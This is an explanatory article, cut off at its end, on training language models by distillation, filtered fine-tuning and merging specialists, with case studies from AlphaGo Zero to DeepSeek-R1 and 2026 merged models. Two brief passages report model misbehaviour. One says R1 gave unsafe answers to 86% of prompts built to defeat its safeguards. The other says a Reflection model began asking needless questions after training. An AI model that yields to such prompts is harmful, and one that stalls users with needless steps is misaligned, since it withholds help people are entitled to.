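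A more direct comparison showed an even larger reduction in computation. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under ten steps and with 50 to 100 times less computation, a figure that excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that distillation lets another model learn the strategy without repeating the search. The experiment supports that view, but it gives no reason to expect a similar reduction on problems that no available teacher can solve.

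The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on its internal company documents, which taught the model about the company but made it worse at following instructions. The company then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B, using general chat prompts that had nothing to do with the documents:

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
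|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost assistant behaviour, and the model kept what it had learned about the company. Developers of large models also use distillation for this purpose. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the training of the Chinese model GLM-5 ends with a distillation pass that recovers capability after several stages of reinforcement learning.

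Ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own answers does not preserve its behaviour in this way. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on unfiltered answers it had written, the model got worse at following instructions. Although the updates from such answers should in theory average to zero, any finite batch differs a little from the average, so each update changes the model slightly. The stored answers then no longer match what the model would write. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new text and the teacher stays fixed, so the teacher's scores pull the student back when it drifts.

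### Showing the teacher the solution or the error

In early 2026, several researchers combined on-policy distillation with the older idea of using a better-informed copy of the student model as its teacher. The copy has extra information in its prompt, such as a solution. Researchers call this self-distillation from privileged information. It needs no stronger model, and the teacher scores every token the student generates.

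In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's demonstration for each task. They first checked that the demonstration made the model a good teacher. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool for a request 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with the demonstration. Its reasoning was also valid in the 50 cases the researchers read. The student then learned to do without the demonstration.

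On a set of medical questions, the method raised the accuracy of the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 43.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations lowered it to 23.5%, because the demonstrations contained no reasoning and the model learned to reason less. The method also taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model then answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, against 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that required it to use the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%.

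Shenfeld and colleagues also report limits of the method. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, apparently because it could not make good use of a demonstration in its prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model scored four points higher than with fine-tuning, and the 14-billion-parameter model seven points higher. Student models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. The researchers suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens during training. The method also did not work well for turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning, and it took about four times as long as fine-tuning.

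*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), in which the teacher's prompt includes feedback on the student's attempt. In one example, a model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that sentence in its prompt, the same model assigns lower probabilities to the part of the program that caused the error and leaves the rest roughly unchanged. If another attempt at the problem succeeded, the teacher's prompt includes it as a sample solution, so one rare success can supply detailed corrections for all the failed attempts in its group.

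The student can learn even from a group of attempts that all fail, if the failures produce error messages. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on programming questions that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, which implies a success rate below about 0.05% per attempt. They trained the model on one question at a time, and it found solutions with about a third as many attempts as independent sampling would have needed. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, a model trained with SDPO scored 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

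A replication in October 2026 found that the LiveCodeBench gain did not extend to new problems. Hübotter and colleagues had trained on every problem with half of its tests hidden, then evaluated the model on the same problems with all the tests. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, reproduced the advantage under those conditions. They then trained on half the problems and tested on the other half:

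| Change on unseen programming problems, in percentage points | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

The results are averages over four runs. SDPO had taught the models to solve the training problems, and they wrote fewer distinct solutions to each. On science questions and tool use, SDPO raised average accuracy on the trained subject from 49.6% to 66.1%, and GRPO raised it to 67.0%. But training with SDPO on any one of four sciences lowered the average score on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO slightly raised it. These findings do not undermine the experiment on very hard questions, because its aim was to solve the same question the model trained on.

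Adhinarta and colleagues also examined On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a method by Zhao and colleagues in which the teacher's prompt contains a written solution to the problem. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives its loss at each position as

$$\ell = \sum_a \min\Big(q(a)\,\big[\log q(a) - \log p(a)\big],\; 0.05\Big)$$

where a runs over all possible next tokens, q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. The cap of 0.05 prevents a single token from dominating the update.

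Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which write long reasoning before answering when a setting called thinking is on. The teacher had thinking on and the student had it off, so the teacher had both the solution and the extra reasoning as advantages. Adhinarta and colleagues varied these two advantages separately. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average score on three mathematics competitions.

| Teacher used in training | Student tested with thinking off | Student tested with thinking on |
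|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Thinking on, correct solution | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| Thinking on, solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| Thinking on, no solution | 44.6% | 65.3% |
| Thinking off, correct solution | 19.5% | 64.6% |

Including the solution did not help, since a solution to the wrong problem worked equally well and leaving the solution out worked better. Students trained by a teacher with thinking on had started to reason at length even with thinking off, and across the Qwen3 models their answers became roughly three to six times as long. They had learned to use the extra computation by default, not to do without it. This can still be worthwhile for a developer who wants better answers from an ordinary prompt, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for each answer.

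A teacher that has read the solution may be a poor example for a student to imitate. The teacher does not need to search for the solution, so it seldom writes words such as "wait" or "perhaps". The student still needs to search, because it has to find the solution itself. Adhinarta and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which imitating such a teacher made students worse at correcting their own mistakes.

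In theory, the ideal teacher would be the student with its successful answers made more likely and nothing else changed. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that distillation from this teacher initially moves the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning. They then measured how closely actual training methods match that direction on new problems, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, GRPO scored +0.12 and the OPSD variants about −0.16. This is evidence that a copy of the model with a solution in its prompt is far from the ideal teacher. But the measure applies only to a very small first step, and a method can score badly and still work. OPSD with a thinking teacher had a negative score but raised accuracy with thinking off by 14 to 25 points.

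The replication tested two recipes on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but did not test Shenfeld and colleagues' method. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage grew with model size, so larger models might make better use of the extra information, but this still needs to be tested on problems held out of training.

### Repeating the cycle

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a general form of this process in the second half of the 2010s, under the name iterated amplification and distillation. It begins with a model that gives quick answers. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of the model and combines the answers. This is slow, but the person and the copies together can answer harder questions than either could alone. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the same answers quickly by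 itself. The cycle then starts again with the new model:

$$M_{n+1} = \text{Distil}\big(\text{Amplify}(M_n)\big)$$

A prompt, a hint or extra reasoning time can also be the amplifier, as search is in Go programs. Christiano wanted to train models to do what a person wants even on tasks too hard for that person to check directly. In 2018 Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei showed that the cycle could work on five simple algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person.

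The proposal assumes that each distillation loses little, which nobody has established for difficult tasks. Some loss of ability is tolerable if amplification gains more. If amplification halves the model's error rate and distillation then adds five percentage points, an error rate of 40% falls to 25% after one round and 17.5% after two, but never below 10%. Losses that amplification does not repair are more serious because they compound. If each round preserves 99% of some desirable trait, such as honesty, 82% remains after 20 rounds, compared with only 36% if each round preserves 95%.

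The measured losses from distilling the slow procedure range from almost nothing (1.5 percentage points on coin flips) to almost everything (46 points on school mathematics). A student that is allowed to write out its working should lose less on mathematics, but it would answer more slowly, and every later round of amplification needs many of its answers.

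## Five past jumps in ability and the part this method played

Each round of distillation can lose something, but the method contributed to five large jumps in ability between 2017 and 2026. In each case, developers trained a model to imitate outputs that were better than its usual ones. They changed other things at the same time, such as the network's design or the amount of human feedback, so the selected outputs account for only part of each jump.

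### AlphaGo Zero: learning the moves that search finds

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind presented in October 2017, looked ahead before each move with a search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed a promising line of play to a new position, which a neural network then evaluated. The network could also propose a move immediately, but the search usually found a stronger one.

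Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the network to propose the search's moves by itself:

1. The program played games against itself and searched before every move.
2. For each position, it stored the search's probabilities for the possible moves, π, which were higher for moves that more simulations had tried. It also stored the eventual winner of the game, z.
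3. Training brought the network's own move probabilities, p, closer to π, and its prediction of the winner, v, closer to z.
4. The improved network guided the next round of searches.

The training minimised the loss

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the last keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term is smallest when the network proposes moves with the same probabilities as the search. Minimising this term is a form of distillation, with the network plus search as the teacher and the network alone as the student.

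A few months earlier, Anthony and colleagues had introduced this kind of loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They called it expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex.

Go avoids two difficulties that language models face when successes are rare. The rules determine the winner, so the verifier makes no mistakes. Successes also never run out, because one side wins every game of self-play. The program did not have to discard the loser's moves, because in most positions the search provided a better target than the network's own proposal, whichever side won.

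Silver and colleagues rated the finished program with and without search. The other programs in the table are earlier versions of AlphaGo, all of which used search and had five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
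| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. Two years after AlphaGo Fan's victory, the network without search, which did not look ahead at all, was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan. It should therefore win about 37% of games against that program, which searched on 176 graphics processors.

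However, the network did not learn everything that search contributed. Search still added 2,130 points, enough that the network alone would almost never beat the full program. This is partly because the search that the network was trained to match kept improving. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that each improved network made the search stronger, so the next round of games was of higher quality.

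Some of the improvement over earlier versions came from a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same games, each of two design changes added about 600 points. For a better test of the loop, they trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting from random play.

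### Llama 2: keeping the best of several answers

A conversation has no winner, so Meta used human preferences to train Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023. It first paid for 27,540 human-written demonstrations. It then found that the model's own answers were often as good as the human ones, and shifted more effort to having people compare pairs of answers. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and used them to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

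In each round, the largest chat model, with 70 billion parameters, generated several answers to every prompt. Meta used a reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. The potential gain was the gap between the best answer and a typical one, which widened as Meta sampled more answers, up to 100. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models in the family on the 70-billion-parameter model's best answers rather than their own.

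The reward models were unreliable when two answers were close in quality. On new comparisons of helpfulness, the helpfulness model agreed with people 81% of the time when they considered one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they saw almost no difference. Its average was 63%. Such a model can still be useful for training, because mistakes between two nearly equal answers do little harm. But it becomes less reliable as the chat model changes and its answers become less like those in the comparisons. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons every week, using answers from the latest chat models.

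The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Meta had trained it only on selected answers from the second version, and these probably contained too little good verse to teach the skill. Repeated fine-tuning probably didn't wear the skill away, because each new version apparently started from the base model. In later rounds, Meta added the best answers from all previous rounds, which it says solved the problem. Meta noticed both the loss and the recovery by reading outputs and published no measurements of either.

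Meta also used a form of context distillation. Early versions of the model stopped following standing instructions, such as "speak as Napoleon", after a few turns of conversation. Meta attached the instruction to every user message while it sampled answers, then deleted all but the first copy before fine-tuning. The resulting model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns.

When GPT-4 was the judge, the last version of Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT in over 60% of comparisons. But human raters, given about 4,000 prompts with no programming or reasoning problems, preferred Llama 2-Chat only 36% of the time and ChatGPT about 32%, and called the rest ties.

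It is hard to say how much of this quality came from best-of-n selection. It was Meta's only method of training on the reward models' scores until the fourth version, and it evidently worked, because the models improved from round to round. After that, Meta added reinforcement learning with PPO. Each round also brought new human judgements and better reward models, so the chat model learned from people as well as from its own outputs.

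### Emu: 2,000 pictures out of billions

Meta's image generator Emu shows what selection can do when the examples do not come from the model. Dai, Hou and colleagues (*Emu*, 2023) first trained a model on 1.1 billion captioned images. It could draw almost anything, but its pictures were often unattractive. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 2,000 exceptionally good existing images.

The selection started from a pool of billions of images. Automatic filters removed images that were offensive, were covered in text or did not match their captions, then used signals such as the number of likes to reduce the pool to 200,000. Trained annotators, told to reject anything mediocre, cut these to 20,000. Finally, specialists who knew the principles of photography chose 2,000 for their composition, lighting, colour and ability to tell a story, which was fewer than one in 500,000 of the original images.

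In side-by-side comparisons of the two models, people preferred the fine-tuned model's picture 82.9% of the time on a standard set of prompts and 91.2% on a set based on real users' requests. Sketches and cartoons improved too, although the selection criteria came from photography. Dai and colleagues saw no loss in the range of things the model could draw.

They also varied the number of images used for fine-tuning and compared each resulting model with SDXL, a leading public image generator at the time:

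| Images used for fine-tuning | Preferred to SDXL |
|---|---|
| None | 24.8% |
| 100 | 60.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% |

The first 100 images produced most of the gain. A hundred images can hardly teach a model to draw thousands of subjects, which supports Dai and colleagues' view that the original model could already make beautiful images and only needed guidance to make them consistently. They did not check whether the best of many images from the original model were as good as Emu's usual output, which would have tested this view directly.

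Two other changes may have contributed to the jump. During fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues raised one setting from 0.02 to 0.1 to encourage strong contrast, which they say makes images more attractive. They also wrote new captions for the 2,000 images by hand, and they suspect these captions explain why the fine-tuned model also followed prompts more closely.

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the small data set for at most 15,000 steps with 64 images each, or up to 480 passes over every image. They stopped while the training loss was still falling because longer training made the model overfit and narrowed the range of subjects it could draw. Fine-tuning could not make up for gaps in the original training, so the model could still struggle with objects it had not already learned to draw.

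### Theorem provers: selection with a reliable checker

As in Go, a computer can judge success in Lean, but a model can write any text as an attempted proof. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so even rare successes can be picked out for training. In 2022 Polu and colleagues at OpenAI used Lean for expert iteration. Their model searched for proofs of a large collection of statements, trained on the proofs that Lean accepted and searched again. As long as the statements varied enough in difficulty, the model progressed from easy ones to harder ones without seeing any human proofs of them. For the same total computation, alternating search and training proved more statements than search alone.

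The method needs a large supply of formal statements. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with the search and learning methods of the company's game-playing programs. To supply it with statements, Google DeepMind had a model translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. Translation errors do limited harm, because a valid proof of a mistranslated statement is still a correct example of a proof. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the contest problems by hand.

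However, AlphaProof did not solve these problems by default. Some solutions took up to three days, during which the system also trained on variations of the problems until it could solve the originals. Developers can use expert iteration this way to reach one hard result without expecting the model to succeed in a single attempt afterwards.

A 2026 system trains the model to repair failed proofs. This matters because more independent attempts may not help. Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, proved 10 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate mathematics competition, with 64 attempts at each problem, and still only 10 with 256.

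Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, found that five kinds of error message accounted for 55% of this prover's failures on PutnamBench, so a repair learned on one problem might work on many others. They collected pairs of failed and valid proofs of the same statement from the prover itself, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write an explanation of how to turn the failed proof into the valid one. After fine-tuning on these examples, the prover could revise its own failures.

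The next stage was expert iteration, in which the prover attempted each training problem and used Lean's error messages to revise its latest attempt until the proof passed or the budget ran out. Li, Tian and Wang turned the successful sequences into new training examples and mixed them with an equal share of problems that the prover had solved directly. Expert iteration took only about 20,000 examples for each of two provers. Li, Tian and Wang report the best PutnamBench results among published models of about 8 and 32 billion parameters with similar computing budgets.

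Part of the gain came from Claude's explanations, and part from a second model that Li, Tian and Wang trained to choose which failed attempt to revise next. The skill of repairing a proof became the default, but the full system still needs many attempts to solve a hard problem.

### DeepSeek-R1: from rare good reasoning to a family of models

DeepSeek used both reinforcement learning and filtered fine-tuning to develop R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The developers began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how they first trained it with GRPO, without any demonstrations, to produce R1-Zero. The reward depended only on the format and on whether the final answer was right.

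The average success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps. Right answers were not very rare to begin with. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts, and a model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time will succeed at least once in 16 attempts 93% of the time. Early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because those models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. In a later experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics improved to 22.3%.

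R1-Zero also used much more computation per attempt than the base model. Its answers grew longer throughout training, and when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the finished R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Sampling more short answers from GPT-4o would not have closed that gap, since a majority vote over 64 answers raised its AIME 2024 score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

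R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek used the model as a source of examples for a better one:

1. It sampled several solutions to each of a few thousand problems from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational style. Fine-tuning V3-Base on these examples produced a model called Dev1.
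2. Reinforcement learning, with an added reward for reasoning in a single language, turned Dev1 into Dev2.
3. DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from Dev2 and kept only correct ones, which gave about 600,000 examples of reasoning. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
4. It went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000 examples to produce Dev3.
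5. A last stage of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, turned Dev3 into R1.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
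| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The step from Dev2 to Dev3 is the clearest evidence for filtered fine-tuning. V3-Base scored about 16% on AIME 2024. Dev3, which is V3-Base trained on selected answers from Dev2 with no reinforcement learning of its own, did at least as well as Dev2. Its four-point lead may be chance, since the test has only 30 problems. The 800,000 training examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion in V3's original training. Creating them took 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 to train R1-Zero. As in the Thinking Machines experiment, finding good ways to reason took far more computation than teaching them to another model.

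The final model, R1, never regained R1-Zero's score on the science questions. It was also much easier to manipulate than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. Without the external filter that DeepSeek recommends, R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time when testers used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, compared with 36% for V3.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models on the same 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The table shows four of the six, with two models for comparison.

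| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's examples | 28.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's examples | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's examples | 72.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B, trained on R1's examples | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B, trained by reinforcement learning instead | 47.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 32.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter model learned far more from imitating the larger model's successes than from its own successes over more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in mathematics but only half as high in programming. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the more efficient way to improve small models, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

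V3-Base may have learned some of these abilities indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that some web pages in V3-Base's training text contained many answers written by those models. DeepSeek also cannot rule out that the text included rephrased test questions. But R1 did nearly as well on the 2025 AIME, which was held after its training, and solved 75% of the problems.

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo's method by having the model search through partial solutions. This did not scale, because there are far more ways to continue a text than a game of Go, and DeepSeek found it difficult to train a model to judge an unfinished solution. Checking only the final answers was simpler and worked better.

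### Was o1 built to train its successors?

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024 and announced a stronger model, o3, in December. The next month, Gwern (2025) argued that much of the point of a model like o1 was "to generate training data for the next model". Each problem that o1 solved could become a training example for o3. If o1 found the answer only after many false starts, OpenAI could delete the false starts and train the next model on the clean solution. On this view, the high cost of o1's long reasoning was partly an investment in a successor that would need less of it.

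OpenAI has said that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning but has published very little about the data behind o1 and o3. Gwern's account is therefore an inference from the models' rapid progress. R1 makes the account more plausible, because DeepSeek successfully did much the same with its own intermediate models.

The account's claim that every false start was removed is doubtful. DeepSeek removed mixed languages and unreadable passages from its examples, but it did not cut every solution down to the direct route. A sample solution it published includes "Wait, that seems too simplified" and a check of the earlier steps. Gandhi and colleagues found that demonstrations of backtracking helped a small model learn, even when they ended in a wrong answer. If OpenAI had deleted every false start, o3 might have learned less about how to recover from one.

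Gwern also warned that this kind of training might raise benchmark scores once, after which progress would return to its usual pace, unless the training transferred to very different tasks. R1's results gave some support to this caution. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 against V3's 39.2%, but on repairs to real software it scored only 49.2% against V3's 42.0%. DeepSeek attributes the small gain to how little reinforcement learning it had done on software tasks, where each attempt takes a long time to check.

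## Merging separately trained specialists into one model

DeepSeek drew most of R1's fine-tuning examples from a single intermediate model. In 2026, several developers used a group of specialists instead. They trained copies of a general model by reinforcement learning, each on one field, such as mathematics, programming or conversation. They then trained the general model to match each specialist in its field, so that one model would have all the improvements.

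### Why developers split the work

One reason to train specialists separately is that different fields need different verifiers. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter South Korean model whose reinforcement learning covered 13 kinds of task. A program can check most mathematics answers almost instantly, but an agent in a terminal may work for 100 turns or an hour before a verifier can judge the result. For spreadsheets and reports, a judge model compares the agent's document with a reference. On questions the model may be unable to answer, a correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0.333 and a wrong answer earns 0. Training on all 13 together would mix fast checks with slow ones, and a fault in one reward could affect the other fields. Motif Technologies therefore grouped them into six separate runs. It trained a seventh specialist, for software engineering,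 by fine-tuning on successful attempts.

Skills can also interfere with each other. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 58.6% to 52.7% after reinforcement learning on following instructions. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) says that after training on tasks in which simulated users left out necessary information, a model began to ask needless questions in other conversations. Reflection had to add a penalty for them.

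### Fine-tuning on the specialists' successes

The simpler way to merge is filtered fine-tuning, with the specialists supplying the examples. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MintAct*, used it for Apple's small models that operate phones, desktop computers and websites from screenshots, and that call software tools to act on what an image shows:

1. They trained one specialist for each of the four fields, all from the same general model.
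2. Each specialist attempted training tasks in its field, four times per task for tool use and once for the others.
3. A judge model kept the successful attempts: about 37,800 for phones, 21,000 for desktops, 7,000 for websites and 24,000 for tool use.
4. They fine-tuned the general model on these attempts, giving each field a quarter of the training.

The table shows the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model. Its last column gives the share of the specialist's gain that the general model acquired.

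| Test | General model | Specialist | Merged model | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones (AndroidWorld) | 63.8 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 108% |
| Desktops (OSWorld-Verified) | 42.6 | 49.2 | 43.1 | 8% |
| Simulated websites (Weblica) | 57.5 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 78% |
| Live websites (Online-Mind2Web) | 30.0 | 39.8 | 36.3 | 64% |
| Tool use (MM-ToolSandBox) | 19.8 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 56% |

Gao and colleagues describe the merged model as matching each specialist, but it gained almost nothing on desktop tasks. A shortage of examples probably wasn't the cause, because the website specialist supplied only a third as many examples as the desktop specialist, and the merged model kept most of the website gain. A final stage of reinforcement learning on phone and desktop tasks together raised the desktop score to 48.9. It also raised the website and tool-use scores, although it included no tasks of either kind.

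Phones and desktops may not have needed separate specialists. When Gao and colleagues trained the general model on both fields together, without merging, it scored within about a point of each specialist. They had to hold each field's share of every update constant, because otherwise the faster environment would have supplied most of the examples.

### Letting each specialist score the general model's text

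The other way to merge is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the general model writes an answer and the specialist for that field scores each token. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter South Korean model with twelve such teachers. Three specialise in reasoning and five in agentic tasks, such as coding and search. The other four cover instruction following, human preferences, safety and knowing when not to answer.

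Upstage rejected fine-tuning on the teachers' answers because the student would not learn from its own mistakes that way. It also left out any reward for correct answers. The student therefore needs to write only one answer per prompt instead of a group to compare, so each update can cover more prompts, and there is no verifier to exploit. By leaving out the reward, Upstage deliberately gave up one way to make the student better than its teachers.

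Motif 3 also learned from its teachers' scores alone, but Motif Technologies and Upstage calculated those scores differently. Motif Technologies scored only the token the student had written at each position. Upstage compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary, which removes the randomness of relying on one sampled token. Reflection also compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary and found that this took about as long as scoring single tokens.

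Motif Technologies and Upstage compare their merged models with other companies' models, not with their own specialist teachers, so their results do not show how much of each specialist's gain the merged model kept. Reflection does compare Beam, its 501-billion-parameter model, with the two teachers used to train it. One teacher specialised in reasoning and agentic tasks, and the other in helpfulness, safety and conversation. The first scored all the mathematics and programming answers, and the second scored all the conversation and safety answers. For instruction-following and long-document tasks, a randomly chosen teacher scored each answer.

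Reflection combined both ways of merging. It first fine-tuned the student on the two specialists' training data and on answers those specialists had written. This alone did not recover both specialists' performance, so Reflection then used on-policy distillation to make up the difference.

| Test | Reasoning and agent teacher | Conversation teacher | Beam after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
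| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.1 | – | 35.2 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |

Beam scored higher than its better listed teacher on 11 of the 15 tests that Reflection reports, and lower on the other four. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The nine-point lead in banking is larger, and may come from combining one teacher's skill with customers and the other's skill with tools. Reflection does not report the student's scores before merging, so readers cannot calculate how much of each gain survived.

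A merged model might also switch between its teachers' habits depending on how a prompt looks, which Reflection calls "split-braining". To test for this, the company put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts, and Beam's reasoning did not get significantly worse. But while building the test, Reflection found that models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the conversation teacher.

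### Storing a specialist in a prompt

Zhang and colleagues reproduced most of the specialists' gains without changing the general model's weights. They used a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) placed in the prompt where words would normally go. Training adjusts only these numbers, to make the general model more likely to write the specialist's successful answers.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 23 pairs of a public model and a specialist trained from it, covering mathematics, programming and agentic tasks. With a soft prompt of 256 vectors, the original model recovered at least 90% of the specialist's gain in 22 of the pairs. For example, Qwen3-32B solved 24.9% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a specialist trained from it solved 44.1%, and the original model with a soft prompt solved 45.7%. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers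 chose some of the prompts by their scores on the test itself. The percentages also mean little where the specialist had gained only two or three points.

They then trained four prompts separately, for mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, and placed them one after another in front of each question. This gave a direct comparison with other ways of merging the same four specialists:

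| Version of the 4-billion-parameter model | Average in the four fields | Average on six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before specialist training | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Four specialists, each in its own field | 66.6% | – |
| On-policy distillation from all four | 67.8% | 53.5% |
| Specialists' weight changes combined arithmetically | 67.5% | 54.1% |
| Four soft prompts together | 67.8% | 56.6% |

All three merged versions scored slightly above the specialists' average. Some skills helped in other fields, since removing the mathematics prompt lowered the science score by 6.5 points. But removing it also raised the programming score by 1.9 points, so the specialists still interfered with each other despite being kept in separate prompts.

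The size of the prompts suggests that the specialists had learned little that was new. This model represents each token with 2,560 numbers, so 256 vectors contain about 655,000 numbers, equal to 0.016% of the model's weight count. The original weights must already have supported most of the computation behind the specialists' answers, and reinforcement learning apparently changed mainly how the model used it. This doesn't mean the learning was trivial, and 655,000 numbers can still store some new information.

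For one mathematics specialist, Zhang and colleagues found that the soft prompt made words such as "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely, so the model questioned its intermediate results more often. The soft prompt, which consists of only a few vectors, closed 86.8% of the gap between the original model and the specialist, as measured by KL divergence. Written instructions to check the work closed at most 2.1%.

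### Losses on harder problems

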